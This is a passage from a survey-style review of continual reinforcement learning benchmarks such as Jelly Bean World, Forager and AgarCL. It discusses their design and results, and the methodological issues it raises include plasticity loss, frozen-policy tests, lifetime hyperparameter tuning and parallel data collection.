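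Under this view, Kumar and colleagues count lost information as forgetting only if it would have helped the agent predict the future. The forgetting scores in CORA and Continual World include every lost skill, even skills for tasks that never come back.

Kumar and colleagues use Rule 110 as their example of a big world. It updates a row of cells that are each on or off. A cell's next value depends only on itself and its two neighbors, yet the rule can carry out any computation. The agent sees some of the cells and predicts their next values. When they trained networks of increasing depth, the prediction error fell roughly as a power of the depth, as the first criterion requires.

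Rule 110 is only a prediction problem, though, with no actions or rewards. In *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis*, Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) object to capping an agent's capacity, because information capacity is hard to measure outside simple cases and a cap removes the benefit of building larger agents. They instead treat the agent as part of the world, like a pattern of cells inside a much larger grid, so the world has more capacity than the agent, however big the agent is.

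The agent's goal in this setting is "interactivity," which rewards behavior that the agent can learn to predict but couldn't predict without further learning. The measure compares the prediction error of an agent that keeps learning with that of a copy that has stopped. The agent creates its own non-stationarity by changing its policy, so nobody has to schedule the changes. Deep nonlinear networks struggled to sustain interactivity, while deep linear networks did better as they grew. But the agent has no external task, so the results are little evidence of how well it would learn to find food or control a robot.

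### Jelly Bean World

*Jelly Bean World* (Platanios, Saparov and Mitchell, 2020), an earlier benchmark, gives the agent a more concrete task, collecting items in a two-dimensional grid with no edges. The agent can never start again.

The simulator generates the map in patches of 64 by 64 cells, each created when the agent comes near. It starts a patch by copying items from an existing one, then makes 10,000 random proposals to add or remove an item, accepting or rejecting each according to a probability formula:

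p(items) ∝ exp[ Σ f(i) + Σ g(i, j) ]

Here f(i) sets how common an item is, and g(i, j) sets how much two items attract or repel each other at a given distance. In the main experiments, jelly beans appear near bananas, walls form straight lines, trees clump into forests and onions appear everywhere.

The agent sees up to eight cells away, and the experimenter can narrow its angle of view or let walls block its sight. It also smells a mixture of everything nearby. At each step, a cell keeps 40% of its scent, receives 14% of the scent in each of the four neighboring cells, and gains the scent of whatever it contains. Scent reaches further than vision, but unlike vision it doesn't show exactly where an item is.

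A reward schedule determines what is worth collecting. The rewards can stay fixed, go through a series of stages or alternate forever. Platanios and colleagues mainly tested PPO with a recurrent network and averaged the results over 20 runs.

In the first experiment, jelly beans were always worth +1 and onions −1. The agents improved for about 1 million steps, then got worse, and within 10 million steps they were collecting nothing. Some stayed in an area they had already emptied, and others turned on the spot. DQN and other agents also got stuck. The decline looks like the walking ant's collapse on a floor with constant friction, but Platanios and colleagues report no comparison with a freshly initialized network. The agents may have lost the ability to learn, or they may have stopped exploring and so had nothing new to learn from.

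An endless map doesn't always cause this collapse. Tang and colleagues later ran DQN in Jelly Bean World for 10 million steps on a simpler map, with jelly beans and onions scattered evenly. By the end, it did about as well as a program that always walks to the nearest visible jelly bean, and it showed no obvious decline. Their network and settings also differed from those used in 2020, so the map may not be the only reason for the different result.

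When Platanios and colleagues swapped the values of jelly beans and onions every 100,000 steps, the agents started almost from scratch after each swap and eventually failed to learn either task. In another experiment, agents that learned to collect jelly beans before they also had to avoid onions learned the full task faster than agents that faced it from the start, but all of them ended up at a similar level.

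The second sense did not always help. Agents with both vision and scent did worse than agents with vision alone, perhaps because scent passes through walls and can lead an agent into a dead end. When the world had no walls and agents had a narrower view, those with only scent did best. Richer input can therefore make a benchmark harder without making it a better test of lifelong learning.

### Why so few researchers used it

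Khetarpal and colleagues highlighted Jelly Bean World in their 2020 survey, but Tang and colleagues know of only two later papers that used it. They suspect this is because of its speed and memory use. The simulator has to keep every patch it has generated in case the agent returns, so memory use grows as the agent explores, and it grows fastest with agents that explore well.

Forager, their replacement, takes up a fixed amount of memory because its grid wraps around. An agent that keeps walking right eventually comes back to where it started. There are two versions, one for ordinary processors and one, called Foragax, that can run hundreds of experiments in parallel on a graphics card. Tang and colleagues timed runs of 10 million steps in each simulator, one run at a time, and averaged five of them:

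| Simulator | Steps per second | Memory | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forager | 159,879 | 0.1 GB | about 1 minute |
| Foragax | 2,678 | 0.6 GB | about 1 hour |
| Jelly Bean World | 487 | 13.2 GB | 5.7 hours |

The test was a worst case for Jelly Bean World, because the agent always walked in the same direction and so kept entering new territory. Jelly Bean World would need less memory if the agent doubled back. A speed difference of more than 300 times still matters, though, when every experiment needs 30 runs.

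DQN's learning curves in a Forager world of 1,000 by 1,000 cells were similar to those in Jelly Bean World. An agent with an 11-by-11 view sees about 0.01% of the Forager world at a time, so the wrapping makes little practical difference. A bigger difference is that food in Forager grows back, which gives agents less reason to explore. An agent in Jelly Bean World can strip an area bare and then has to move on, but in Forager it can often stay where it is.

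### Narrowing the view

In Forager, the agent moves up, down, left or right and collects mushrooms. It sees a square area centered on itself, and changing the size of that area is the easiest way to control the difficulty.

Tang and colleagues tested this in a small world with two patches of food, which they call biomes. The left biome has morels, which are worth 30 points but grow back slowly. The right biome has oyster mushrooms, worth 1 point, and deathcaps, worth −1, which both grow back quickly. A good forager eats oyster mushrooms most of the time and crosses to the left biome whenever the morels have grown back.

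DQN learned this well with a view of 7 by 7 cells, eating almost nothing but oyster mushrooms and rarely visiting the morels. With a view of 3 by 3 or 5 by 5, it couldn't see across the gap and wandered with no apparent purpose. Remembering where the morels grow would have helped, but the network used here has no memory and reacts only to the current view.

This test measures how much an agent loses when it can't see far. The mushrooms and their values never change, so, as Tang and colleagues acknowledge, the test does not require endless learning.

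### Relearning after every switch

To make agents keep learning, Tang and colleagues built another two-biome world and changed the rewards every 250,000 steps. Purple and orange mushrooms grow in both biomes, but their values depend on the biome and on the period:

| Mushroom | Odd-numbered periods | Even-numbered periods |
|---|---|---|
| Purple, top biome | +4 | −14 |
| Orange, top biome | −2 | −8 |
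| Purple, bottom biome | −8 | −2 |
| Orange, bottom biome | −14 | +4 |

In each period, only one color in one biome is worth eating. The agent sees a window of 9 by 9 cells, which is so small that the biomes look much the same, although walls offer some clues to its position. It also receives its last action and reward, but no signal when the values change.

Ordinary DQN got slightly worse over the run. PPO scored lower and declined sharply. Both fell well short of a search program with access to the position and current value of every mushroom.

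Tang and colleagues then added remedies for loss of plasticity. They left out methods such as EWC that need to know the task boundaries.

| Remedy | How it works | With DQN | With PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| L2 Init | Pulls weights toward their starting values | Helped | Stopped the decline |
| L2 | Penalizes large weights | No significant gain | Largely stopped the decline |
| Shrink & Perturb | Shrinks the weights and adds noise | No significant gain | Largely stopped the decline |
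| CReLU | Uses units that can't fall silent | Helped | Not tested |
| ReDo | Resets inactive units | Helped | Not tested |
| PT-DQN | Keeps separate long-term and short-term value estimates | No significant gain | Not tested |

Only L2 Init helped both learners, and no remedy brought either of them close to the search program. PT-DQN brought no gain here, even though it comes from one of the two papers that had used Jelly Bean World. DQN had lost little plasticity, so its improvements came mostly from adjusting faster after each switch. All the agents, including the basic ones, used layer normalization, which seems to protect plasticity. The remedies might have made a bigger difference without it.

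### Memory helps more

The simplest form of memory that Tang and colleagues tried was a running average of recent rewards, added to the network's input as a single extra number. With the setting they chose, each new average is roughly

new average = 0.9 × old average + 0.1 × latest reward

A negative average suggests the agent has been eating the wrong mushrooms. Adding the average clearly improved both learners. DQN with the average did as well as DQN with ReDo, the best of the remedies, and at times matched the search program. PPO with the average still declined, but much more slowly.

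They also tried recurrent networks, which learn what to remember. A recurrent DQN did better than plain DQN but worse than DQN with the running average. RTU-PPO, a version of PPO with a recurrent layer, was the best learning agent. It performed almost as well as the search program, varied little from run to run and showed no loss of plasticity.

RTU-PPO differs from plain PPO in more than its memory. Its recurrent layer has 1,024 outputs, while the corresponding layer in plain PPO has 512 units, and the two agents used different settings. But the running average helped both PPO and DQN, and it adds only one input without changing the rest of the network. Memory is therefore the most likely reason for most of the improvement.

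This result complicates the study of plasticity loss. Plain PPO got worse with every switch, which looks like a network losing its ability to learn, and regularizing the weights prevented the decline. Giving the agent better information about its situation also prevented the decline, and led to a higher score than regularization did. A researcher who tested only memoryless agents would have missed this more effective solution.

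### What happens when learning stops

Tang and colleagues also tested frozen policies by stopping weight updates after 5 million steps and letting the agents continue for the rest of the run. Plain DQN and PPO both performed worse, because each could gather food effectively only in the biome that had been profitable when learning stopped.

Performance also dropped for every agent with memory, including RTU-PPO. But the frozen versions of RTU-PPO and the agents with a running average did better than all the other frozen agents. Their memory apparently let them respond to some of the changes without updating their weights.

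RTU-PPO's drop is good evidence that it was relearning its policy at every switch, as Tang and colleagues conclude, but it doesn't show that the task requires endless learning. RTU-PPO had trained with constant weight updates, so it never had to rely on memory alone. If an agent were trained to perform well with fixed weights, as RL² was for robot wrestling, its performance might not drop at all.

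An agent with memory could do very well here with one fixed policy. It would eat purple mushrooms in the top biome until they brought a penalty, then move to the bottom biome and eat orange ones until those did too. If it could count to 250,000, it would avoid the penalty. Tang and colleagues say that a recurrent agent could in principle learn to anticipate the switches.

The relearning test is therefore a larger version of the corridor whose reward alternates between its two ends. In the notation M(z), z has only two values and switches between them on a hidden schedule, whatever the agent does. This is a synthetic modification, like changing the friction under a walking ant. Tang and colleagues note that many papers add non-stationarity to a known environment, and in this test they do the same to their own.

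The world also isn't big in the sense of the hypothesis. The agent can't see most of it at once, but it only needs to know eight mushroom values, the layout of two biomes and the length of a period, which even a small network can store. The difficulty comes from what is hidden, and a larger grid wouldn't give the agent more to learn.

### Species that die out

A harder version of Forager comes closer to change that arises from the agent's own behavior. It has four biomes, each with its own species of mushroom. When the agent has eaten 10,000 mushrooms of one species, that species dies out, and a new one with a random color and a new pattern of rewards replaces it. The environment can keep producing new species indefinitely without anyone having to design them.

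The rewards also change by themselves. Each species' value follows a sum of ten sine and cosine waves, scaled to lie between −1 and 1, and stays constant for 1,000 steps at a time. The simulator then subtracts the average over all four species, so at least one species always has a value of zero or more. Every 100 steps, a signal appears for 10 steps to indicate the best biome, which the agent has to remember after the signal disappears.

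Tang and colleagues tested PPO and RTU-PPO, each with and without the running average of rewards, for 10 million steps. All four stopped improving early. RTU-PPO with the running average scored slightly higher than the others, but none scored as high as the two search programs. One search program could see the whole grid, while the other had the same limited view as the learners. Both knew the current rewards, so the comparison isn't entirely fair to the learners.

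It isn't clear how much of the difficulty comes from extinction. The rewards change 10,000 times in 10 million steps, whatever the agent does. An agent that ate a mushroom every ten steps would cause only 100 extinctions in the same time, so most of the change is still exogenous. Running the same world with extinction switched off would show how much the new species add to the difficulty.

An advantage of extinction is that better agents face more change, since they eat more. But this also makes methods harder to compare, because two methods that behave differently no longer face the same sequence of species. An agent that eats very little may never face a new species.

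The early plateau is hard to interpret because a flat learning curve could come from an agent that relearns at a steady pace or from one that has stopped learning anything useful. The amount of experience may also matter. Recurrent PPO learned to forage reliably in ForageWorld, a more complex foraging game, but it collected experience from many copies of the game at once and received help with learning its own position. The agents in Forager had a single stream of experience and no such help.

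A fixed policy might be enough in this version too, although Tang and colleagues designed it so that agents must learn forever. An agent could remember the last signal, go to that biome and eat whatever grows there, regardless of color. It would need good memory and navigation, but it wouldn't have to learn anything new when a species is replaced. Tang and colleagues report no frozen-policy test for this version. Such a test would be an easy way to find out whether the agents are still learning, though a drop in performance would again show only that those particular agents need to keep learning.

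## Change caused by play itself: AgarCL

AgarCL ties change more closely to the agent's behavior than Forager does. Mohamed, Nekhomiazh and colleagues (2025) built it from Agar.io, an online game in which players steer round cells through an arena and eat anything smaller than themselves. *The Cell Must Go On*, their paper on AgarCL, was published in the *Reinforcement Learning Journal* in 2026.

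Like earlier critics, Mohamed and colleagues object to sudden, hand-made task switches. In Agar.io, most change is gradual and follows from play. The game's designers made it for people to play, and Mohamed and colleagues kept even its minor rules to limit the influence of their own choices. This addresses Khetarpal and colleagues' worry about hand-engineered environments more directly than most benchmarks do.

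### A bigger cell plays a different game

The agent starts as a single cell with a mass of 25. Eating a pellet adds 1, and eating a smaller cell adds that cell's whole mass. Viruses, each with a mass of 100, either burst a cell into pieces or become food, depending on the cell's size. At each step, the agent sets its direction with a cursor, and it can also split its cells in half or eject a little mass. It sees a 128 by 128 pixel image of the area around its cells.

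A cell's speed depends on its mass:

v = 100 / mass^0.439

This gives a speed of about 24 at mass 25, 13 at mass 100 and 5 at mass 1,000. Each doubling of mass cuts a cell's speed by about a quarter. A large cell can split to catch a faster one, but the halves are easier for rivals to eat.

Cells also lose 0.2% of their mass every second. To keep its size, a cell of mass 25 needs one pellet every 20 seconds, while a cell of mass 1,000 needs two every second. As the agent grows, its view zooms out, so pellets and rivals look smaller.

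When a rival eats the agent, the agent returns with a mass of 25, but the rest of the world does not reset. The rival keeps the mass it gained, so a mistake in one life makes the next one harder.

The reward at each step is the change in the agent's mass. Over a run, the rewards add up to the agent's current mass minus its starting mass, as long as being eaten counts as a loss. The paper describes the reward on returning after death as the mass at death minus the starting mass, which would give a large cell a positive reward for dying. This must be a sign error, because the stated purpose is to discourage death and the reward formula gives the opposite sign.

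### Fixed laws and changing circumstances

In the notation M(z), the agent's mass is part of the state rather than z, and the rule that links mass to speed never changes. Similarly, a chess endgame calls for different skills from the opening, although the rules stay the same. Mohamed and colleagues acknowledge that AgarCL may look non-stationary only because the agent's view is limited.

The rivals also follow fixed, hand-written rules, so their tactics stay the same even as their sizes change during the game. All of them collect the nearest pellet when they have nothing more urgent to do, and some also hunt smaller cells, flee from larger ones, or do both.

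Such change can still be a problem for a learner. An agent that stays large for a million steps trains only on what large cells see and do, so it may lose the skills it needs when a rival eats it and it has to start small again.

AgarCL may not fit the big world hypothesis, although Mohamed and colleagues suggest it does. They show an expert game in which the player outgrows every rival within 5,000 time steps and can then see the whole arena. For a player that good, much of the change happens early in the game.

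### A game that nothing learned

The full game has 8 rivals, 10 viruses and 500 pellets, which the simulator tops up every 600 ticks, or 10 seconds at normal speed. Mohamed and colleagues trained DQN, PPO and SAC for 160 million frames, with 10 runs each. None of them learned an effective policy. The final scores were 4 for DQN, 8 for PPO and 22 for SAC, compared with 0.06 for random play. If these scores are the mass gained, even SAC's cells had an average mass of only about 47, less than the 50 a cell needs to split.

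These results don't give a useful ranking of the three methods. SAC came first, but PPO was the strongest in most of the easier settings. CORA's household tasks had the same limitation. When every method fails, a benchmark shows that the problem is hard but does little to help researchers choose between methods or tell whether a new idea is an improvement.

The settings may also have contributed to the failure. To avoid tuning for one run length, Mohamed and colleagues reused the settings that worked best in a smaller game with no rivals, no viruses and no loss of mass. They also found that PPO often collapsed in one small game when it used settings tuned for another. Better settings might therefore have raised the full-game scores, though the size of any gain is unknown.

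Finding out would take a lot of machine time, since one SAC run takes more than seven days on a single machine and ten runs take over two months. Most of that time must go into training the networks, because AgarCL runs at about 4,650 frames per second with a random agent, so 160 million frames would take less than ten hours.

### What the mini-games are for

Meinert, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem*, recommend linking evidence to particular abilities instead of relying on a single overall score. AgarCL's mini-games serve this purpose by isolating parts of the full game. In the first six, the agent is alone and only has to collect pellets, which either form a square path or lie scattered at random. Mohamed and colleagues ran each game both in short episodes and as one continuous run without resets, and tuned every method separately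 for each version. The table gives the score of the best learning agent and of a human player:

| Mini-game | Episodes: best agent | Episodes: human | Continuous: best agent | Continuous: human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Path, no mass loss | 642 (DQN) | 700 | 619 (DQN) | 700 |
| 2. Path, mass loss | 398 (PPO) | 682 | 2 (SAC) | 682 |
| 3. Path, mass loss, starting mass 1,000 | 298 (PPO) | 612 | −975 (all) | −480 |
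| 4. Scattered, no mass loss | 1,189 (DQN) | 2,876 | 21,997 (SAC) | 23,000 |
| 5. Scattered, mass loss | 650 (PPO) | 1,600 | 4,018 (PPO) | 7,215 |
| 6. Scattered, mass loss, starting mass 1,000 | 812 (PPO) | 1,452 | 5,064 (PPO) | 7,215 |

A score of −975 means that a cell shrank from 1,000 to 25. Without resets, an agent that strays from the path may never find it again, so the second and third games became impossible for all three methods. Mohamed and colleagues write that no agent succeeded on the path without resets, but DQN came close to the human score in the first game.

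Some methods outperform others in the mini-games, unlike in the full game. In episodes with scattered pellets, DQN scored three times as much as PPO when cells kept their mass, but only a third as much when they lost it. The number of pellets matters even more. When Mohamed and colleagues halved it in the continuous version of game 5, PPO's score fell from 4,018 to 144.

They also gave PPO memory by adding a recurrent layer. In the continuous games, this raised its score from 4,018 to 5,329 in game 5, lowered it from 5,064 to 4,036 in game 6, and didn't help in games 2 and 3. In Forager, by contrast, memory helped more than any remedy for plasticity loss. Mohamed and colleagues report no test of memory in the full game, where remembering a rival that has moved out of view might be more useful.

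Other mini-games add a single rival. In a large arena with plenty of food, PPO learned to avoid an aggressive rival while collecting pellets, and scored 1,037 compared with a human's 2,035. In a smaller arena with less food, it scored 267. No method learned to grow reliably and then eat its rival, even when the rival never attacked.

In the last mini-game, the agent, with a mass of 3,000, faces a motionless rival of 5,000 behind a row of viruses. It should shoot mass at the viruses to break up the rival, then eat the pieces. The agent can see the whole arena, cells don't lose mass over time, and every episode starts from the same position. All three methods learned to stay still. This failure has little to do with a changing world, because almost nothing changes unless the agent acts. The agents never discovered a sequence of actions that is rewarded only at the end. A low score in the full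 game could have the same cause, so it isn't necessarily evidence of a failure at lifelong learning.

### Stopping the learning

To test whether agents benefit from continued learning in AgarCL, Mohamed and colleagues first needed a version that an agent could learn. They kept the eight rivals but raised the number of pellets from 500 to 1,024 and made pellets and viruses return every 120 ticks instead of every 600. PPO learned a reasonable policy in this version. They froze copies of the policy after 32 and 48 million steps and let each copy keep playing. The frozen policies did well at first, but their performance eventually collapsed. Mohamed and colleagues conclude that a policy learned at one time stops working as the environment evolves.

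Mohamed and colleagues also report that with four rivals instead of eight, PPO learned a stable way of collecting pellets and avoiding opponents, and freezing it caused no such collapse. But in a test in the appendix with four rivals and 500 pellets, the policy frozen at 32 million steps did collapse. The one frozen at 48 million did not, though they suspect it would have if they had waited longer. The number of rivals therefore does not reliably predict whether a frozen policy will last.

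When a frozen policy does well early and then collapses, the cause can only be a change in the state of the world, such as the sizes and positions of the cells, because the policy and the rules of the game stayed the same. The policy must have ended up in situations that it handled badly. Whether a better fixed policy could have handled them remains open.

Lan, Zhang and Hsieh (2023) show in *Can Agents Run Relay Race with Strangers?* that a trained policy can be brittle even in a world that doesn't change. They let one trained agent control a simulated robot, then handed control to another partway through. PPO agents controlling a humanoid failed in 3.9% of ordinary tests, but in 81.6% of handovers from other PPO agents. The robot was still under control at each handover, but its posture was unfamiliar to the new agent. With a more stable four-legged robot, PPO agents failed in only about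 4% of handovers.

A continuous run gives a brittle policy more chances to fail. If the policy has a one-in-a-million chance at each step of entering a situation it can't get out of, it will be stuck in about 10% of runs after 100,000 steps and in more than 99% after 5 million. In AgarCL, a rival can free a stuck agent by eating it, but the agent then returns as a tiny cell among larger ones, which may be another situation it handles badly.

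Training a policy on more varied states before freezing it may reduce brittleness, as continued learning does. Lan and colleagues reduced SAC's failures by more than a factor of three in most settings by restarting it from states it had visited earlier in training. AgarCL can save and reload the state of its world, so researchers could similarly train a policy on a mixture of early states and states from after the collapse, then freeze it. If that policy lasted, the original one had needed more varied training rather than continued learning. If every such policy collapsed, the case for continued learning would be much stronger, at least for networks of that size.

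Other frozen-policy tests are easier to interpret. In the Rusting Pendulum experiment by Behdin and colleagues, friction builds up in the joint, so a fixed policy fails because the physics has changed. In Forager, the rewards had changed. Even then, Kumar and colleagues point out that a non-stationary environment can have an optimal policy that eventually stops changing.

### Why did PPO decline?

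PPO also got worse when it kept learning. In the easier setting, its performance began to fall before 100 million frames. It is unclear whether the frozen copies were saved before or after this point, because the paper gives their ages in steps, and a step may equal four frames.

Mohamed and colleagues added three remedies for plasticity loss to PPO, using settings recommended by the original papers. The table gives the final scores over 10 runs:

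| Method | What it does | Average | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | No remedy | 763 | 1,014 |
| Shrink and Perturb | Every 500,000 steps, shrinks all weights to 40% and adds a little of a fresh network | 2,074 | 1,868 |
| Continual Backpropagation | Keeps replacing a small share of little-used units | 3,676 | 4,382 |
| ReDo | Every 2 million steps, resets units that are nearly inactive | 4,234 | 5,041 |

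The appendix labels these as full-game results, but the main text places the comparison in the easier setting. The main text must be right, because PPO scored only 8 in the full game.

None of the three remedies showed PPO's decline, and each finished with an average about two standard errors above PPO's. This suggests they help, but the differences among them are too uncertain to rank them. Three of the four standard deviations are larger than their averages, so a few runs probably did very well while many others hardly grew. In the harder setting, with 500 pellets and slower regrowth, Mohamed and colleagues saw little sign of learning with any remedy.

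Loss of plasticity is therefore a plausible cause of PPO's decline, but Mohamed and colleagues did not investigate further. The remedies could also have helped by changing the agent's behavior, for example by getting it out of a corner, where DQN and SAC often got stuck in the mini-games. One could test this by putting the declining network and a freshly initialized one into copies of the same saved world and comparing how quickly they improve. Mohamed and colleagues suspect that the main obstacles are instead exploration and linking actions to rewards that come much later, and the virus mini-game supports this view.

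### From scripted rivals to learning ones

AgarCL is easy to change. Its *Environment Details* lists settings for the size of the arena, the numbers of pellets, viruses and rivals, the penalty for dying and the type of observation. Researchers can use these settings to look for a difficulty between the mini-games and the full game, where methods can learn something but their results still differ. But choosing the settings is also a synthetic modification. Mohamed and colleagues had to edit the food supply to get a game in which they could study continued learning.

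Researchers will also have to report their settings carefully. The documented default arena is 550 units wide with 350 pellets, while the arena in the paper's main text is 350 units wide with 500 pellets, making food about 3.5 times as dense. The appendix gives the width as 128, which would make food denser still. The software also runs in episodes by default, so users have to switch on the continuous version, which is the benchmark's main purpose.

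Adding rivals that learn would be a bigger extension, because their tactics would change in response to the agent's. Mohamed and colleagues call this a promising direction, but AgarCL currently allows only one learning agent. The code it builds on, AgarLE, already lets several agents play in the same game, so the extension looks feasible.

Another option is *GoBigger*, a similar platform that Zhang, Zhang and colleagues designed for teams of learning agents. Its largest setup has 24 agents in four teams, but it divides play into episodes of at most 12 minutes. Mohamed and colleagues also found it slower, measuring 205 frames per second in GoBigger and 4,212 in AgarCL with the same type of observation.

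Training takes more computation than any other part of AgarCL, and rivals that learn would add to it. If each of the eight rivals trained its own network, a run could need up to nine times as much computation for learning. Sharing one network among the rivals would require less computation but might make them all play alike. Scores would also be harder to interpret, as they were in RoboSumo, because the agent and its rivals would be learning from playing each other.

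## What artificial change does to the results

AgarCL has no scheduled task switches, but it is hard to tell why an agent fails in the full game. Results from edited environments are much easier to interpret. However, the editing often gives the agent, or the researcher who tunes it, help that a deployed system would not have.

### Announced switches

EWC and PackNet need a signal that marks when one task ends and the next begins. Meinert and colleagues distinguish this boundary signal from a task label, which the agent uses to select the right behavior. The boundary signal triggers the learning method to protect what the agent has just learned. Continual World and COOM supply both signals, so their rankings apply to agents that receive both. PackNet did best in Continual World, but it could not run unchanged on a robot whose joints wear out gradually, because there would be no obvious moment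 to freeze the weights.

Episode resets also help the agent. Meinert and colleagues point out that a reset can refill resources, undo damage the agent has done and move it out of a bad position. Continual World, CORA and COOM all use resets. Without resets, two of AgarCL's path-following games became impossible for every method.

Some deployed agents get a signal when their task changes. For example, a company that changes what it wants a system to do can tell the system. Other changes, such as a robot's joints wearing out or a market shifting, come without a signal. For those cases, experimenters can withhold the signal and see how much it mattered. In MEAL, removing the task label made almost no difference. The agent can also try to detect switches from its reward, as in CRLMaze, if the change is large enough to notice.

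### Recognizing one of a few tasks

If there are only ten tasks, an agent with memory can work out which one it is facing even without the task label, and use the behavior it learned for that task.

Caccia, Mueller and colleagues (2022), in *Task-Agnostic Continual Reinforcement Learning*, studied an agent that could do this. Their method, 3RL, adds two things to SAC. One is replay of experience from earlier tasks. The other is a recurrent network that compresses recent states, actions and rewards into a summary z, which the policy uses in place of a task label. When the agent has met n tasks, plain replay gives the current one only 1/n of each training batch. In some runs, the researchers guaranteed it at least a fifth:

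share of the current task = max(1/n, 0.2)

The published pseudocode has "min" instead of "max," which contradicts the guarantee in the text and must be a slip.

The 3RL experiments used two sequences of robot-arm tasks. CW10 consists of the ten tasks of Continual World, with 1 million steps each. MW20 consists of the first 20 tasks of Meta-World, with 500,000 steps each, so the agent must learn twice as many tasks in the same total number of steps. Over eight runs, 3RL had the highest success rate on both sequences, even compared with agents that received task labels. On MW20 it also matched a version of itself that trained on all 20 tasks at once, while the other replay methods fell far short of their multi-task versions. The comparison covered only variants of fine-tuning and replay, so it did not include PackNet.

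Adding a task label to 3RL brought no further gain. The recurrent network also didn't help agents that trained on a single task, so its advantage came from handling several. Caccia and colleagues suggest that it reduces conflict between tasks, where updates for different tasks pull the weights in different directions. In the robot experiments, success correlated with this conflict at −0.75 and with unstable training at −0.81. But these correlations don't show which caused which, since an agent may train more smoothly because it is doing well.

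3RL may be looking up a known task or adapting to whatever it meets. Caccia and colleagues favor the second explanation, partly because z keeps changing during an episode, while a simple label would stay the same. But the final test used the same 10 or 20 tasks as the training, so it can't show which explanation is right. Tasks the agent had never seen would be a better test. Their larger experiment, with more than 80,000 runs on artificial problems, also gives mixed support. Memory helped more when problems had many dimensions or training was short, as they had predicted, but its advantage did not depend on the number of tasks.

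3RL also still uses the boundaries, because it stores current and old experience separately and moves the current data into the old store at each switch. Caccia and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest sampling recent experience more often instead, which would not need a signal that a switch has happened.

In the Forager experiments by Tang and colleagues, a later test with hidden switches, memory again helped more than the remedies for plasticity loss. A useful robot should recognize familiar situations, but success on a small set of recurring tasks is weak evidence that an agent can keep learning new ones.

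### Tuning on the whole lifetime

In the experiments on artificial problems, 3RL's advantage disappeared when Caccia and colleagues compared only the best 10% of runs. Good settings, including the learning rate and the amount of random exploration, mattered more than the choice of method. Researchers usually find such settings by running an agent for its whole lifetime many times and keeping the best version, but a deployed agent has only one lifetime.

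Mesbahi, Panahi and colleagues (2024), in *K-percent Evaluation for Lifelong Reinforcement Learning*, proposed a stricter procedure:

1. Choose a lifetime of n steps and a small percentage k.
2. Run every combination of settings for only the first k percent of those steps.
3. Keep the combination that did best in this window, for example over its final tenth.
4. Start new agents with those settings and run them for all n steps, with no further tuning.

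They tried it in four environments.

| Environment | Learner | Lifetime in steps | Steps for tuning | What changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catch, a game of catching falling objects | DQN | 10 million | 100,000 | Two entries of the observation trade places every 10,000 steps |
| Cart-pole, balancing a pole on a cart | DQN | 10 million | 100,000 | Nothing |
| Four-legged robot | SAC | 1 million | 10,000, after 10,000 random steps | The task switches from walking to running halfway |
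| Jelly Bean World | DQN | 1.5 million | 300,000 | Some items alternate between −1 and +2 points every 150,000 steps |

In Catch and Cart-pole, the agents learned well during the first 100,000 steps, but their performance then collapsed. The four-legged robot learned to walk faster than one with standard settings, but it learned almost nothing about running after the switch.

The Jelly Bean World run has ten periods of 150,000 steps. Mesbahi and colleagues count ten reward swaps, although the tenth would fall on the last step. They set k to 20 so that the tuning window would include each version of the rewards once. The tuned agents at first did better than agents with standard settings, but they did worse over the whole lifetime.

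Tuning on a short window favored settings that learn fast. In Catch, tuning on 1% of the lifetime selected a learning rate of 0.001, while tuning on the whole lifetime selected 0.0001. In Cart-pole, agents tuned on 1% of the lifetime took random actions 1% of the time, compared with 10% for agents tuned on all of it.

Several remedies for plasticity loss did well under the 1% limit, and in Catch nearly all of them did, so the test was not impossible. One could still object that the limit is harsh and that an experienced engineer would have chosen a more cautious learning rate. Performance did improve as the window grew.

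No remedy worked everywhere, however. Pulling weights toward their starting values helped most in Jelly Bean World but made the four-legged robot perform worse. Layer normalization, which rescales the signals inside the network, was the most reliable remedy in Cart-pole and the least useful in Jelly Bean World. CReLU did well at first in Jelly Bean World but collapsed after the third swap, at step 450,000. This was well after the tuning window had closed, so tuning could not have revealed the collapse.

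Artificial change can make this problem worse, but it can't be the cause, because the problem also occurs in Cart-pole, where nothing changes. If the rewards swap every 150,000 steps throughout the run, tuning on the whole run can fit the learning rate to that interval. A good score then partly reflects the researcher's knowledge of the schedule.

The published version, *Lifetime tuning is incompatible with continual reinforcement learning* (2025), presents lifetime tuning as an explanation for the field's mixed progress. Its evidence covers two learning methods and four environments, which is too narrow to establish this for the whole field. But research on image classification is consistent with this explanation. In *Hyperparameters in Continual Learning*, Cha and Cho (2025) tuned methods on one set of images and tested them on another. In more than 8,000 experiments, most of the leading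 methods did not match their published performance.

The fix, tuning on short runs, takes less computing time than tuning on long ones. Tang and colleagues used it for most of their Forager experiments, tuning on 10% of the lifetime. In the relearning test, that was 1 million steps, or four of the forty reward periods.

### Many copies at once

To save time, researchers often run many copies of a simulator and train one network on all the experience. Mayor, Obando-Ceron and colleagues examined how this affects PPO in *The Impact of On-Policy Parallelized Data Collection on Deep Reinforcement Learning Networks* (2025). They trained a separate agent on each of ten Atari games for 100 million steps, with five runs per setting.

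The standard PPO agent plays 8 copies of the game for 128 steps each, then updates its network on the resulting 1,024 steps. It scored higher when it played 128 copies for 8 steps each, with the same amount of data per update. Many short stretches of play cover more situations than a few long ones, in which each screen closely resembles the last.

Adding copies without shortening the stretches left the networks with fewer inactive units, smaller weights, more varied internal features and less extreme gradients, all of which researchers associate with better plasticity. Extra copies also offset the harm from overtraining. PPO normally goes through each batch of data four times. Going through it eight times hurt performance, but doubling the number of copies fully restored it.

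This evidence of better plasticity is indirect. Each agent played one game throughout, so the experiment didn't test whether the network could still learn something new. The total number of steps was also fixed, so agents with more data per batch went through fewer rounds of updates, which alone could have kept their weights small. With PQN, a relative of DQN, extra copies helped only slightly.

Mayor and colleagues present parallel training as a benefit. Tang and colleagues cite the same work as a warning that parallel training can hide loss of plasticity, one of the main problems lifelong benchmarks are supposed to reveal. That is a reasonable inference for PPO. A method could look robust on a benchmark that runs hundreds of parallel copies of the environment and then fail on a single robot.

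The same effect may have influenced the results from MEAL. Tomilin and colleagues found less loss of plasticity there than earlier studies had, even though training lasted more than 10 billion steps. They suspect that the separate output layer for each kitchen protected the network. But MEAL gets its speed from a graphics processor, presumably by running many copies of each kitchen at once, and this could have protected plasticity too. Repeating the experiment with a single copy would help separate the two explanations.

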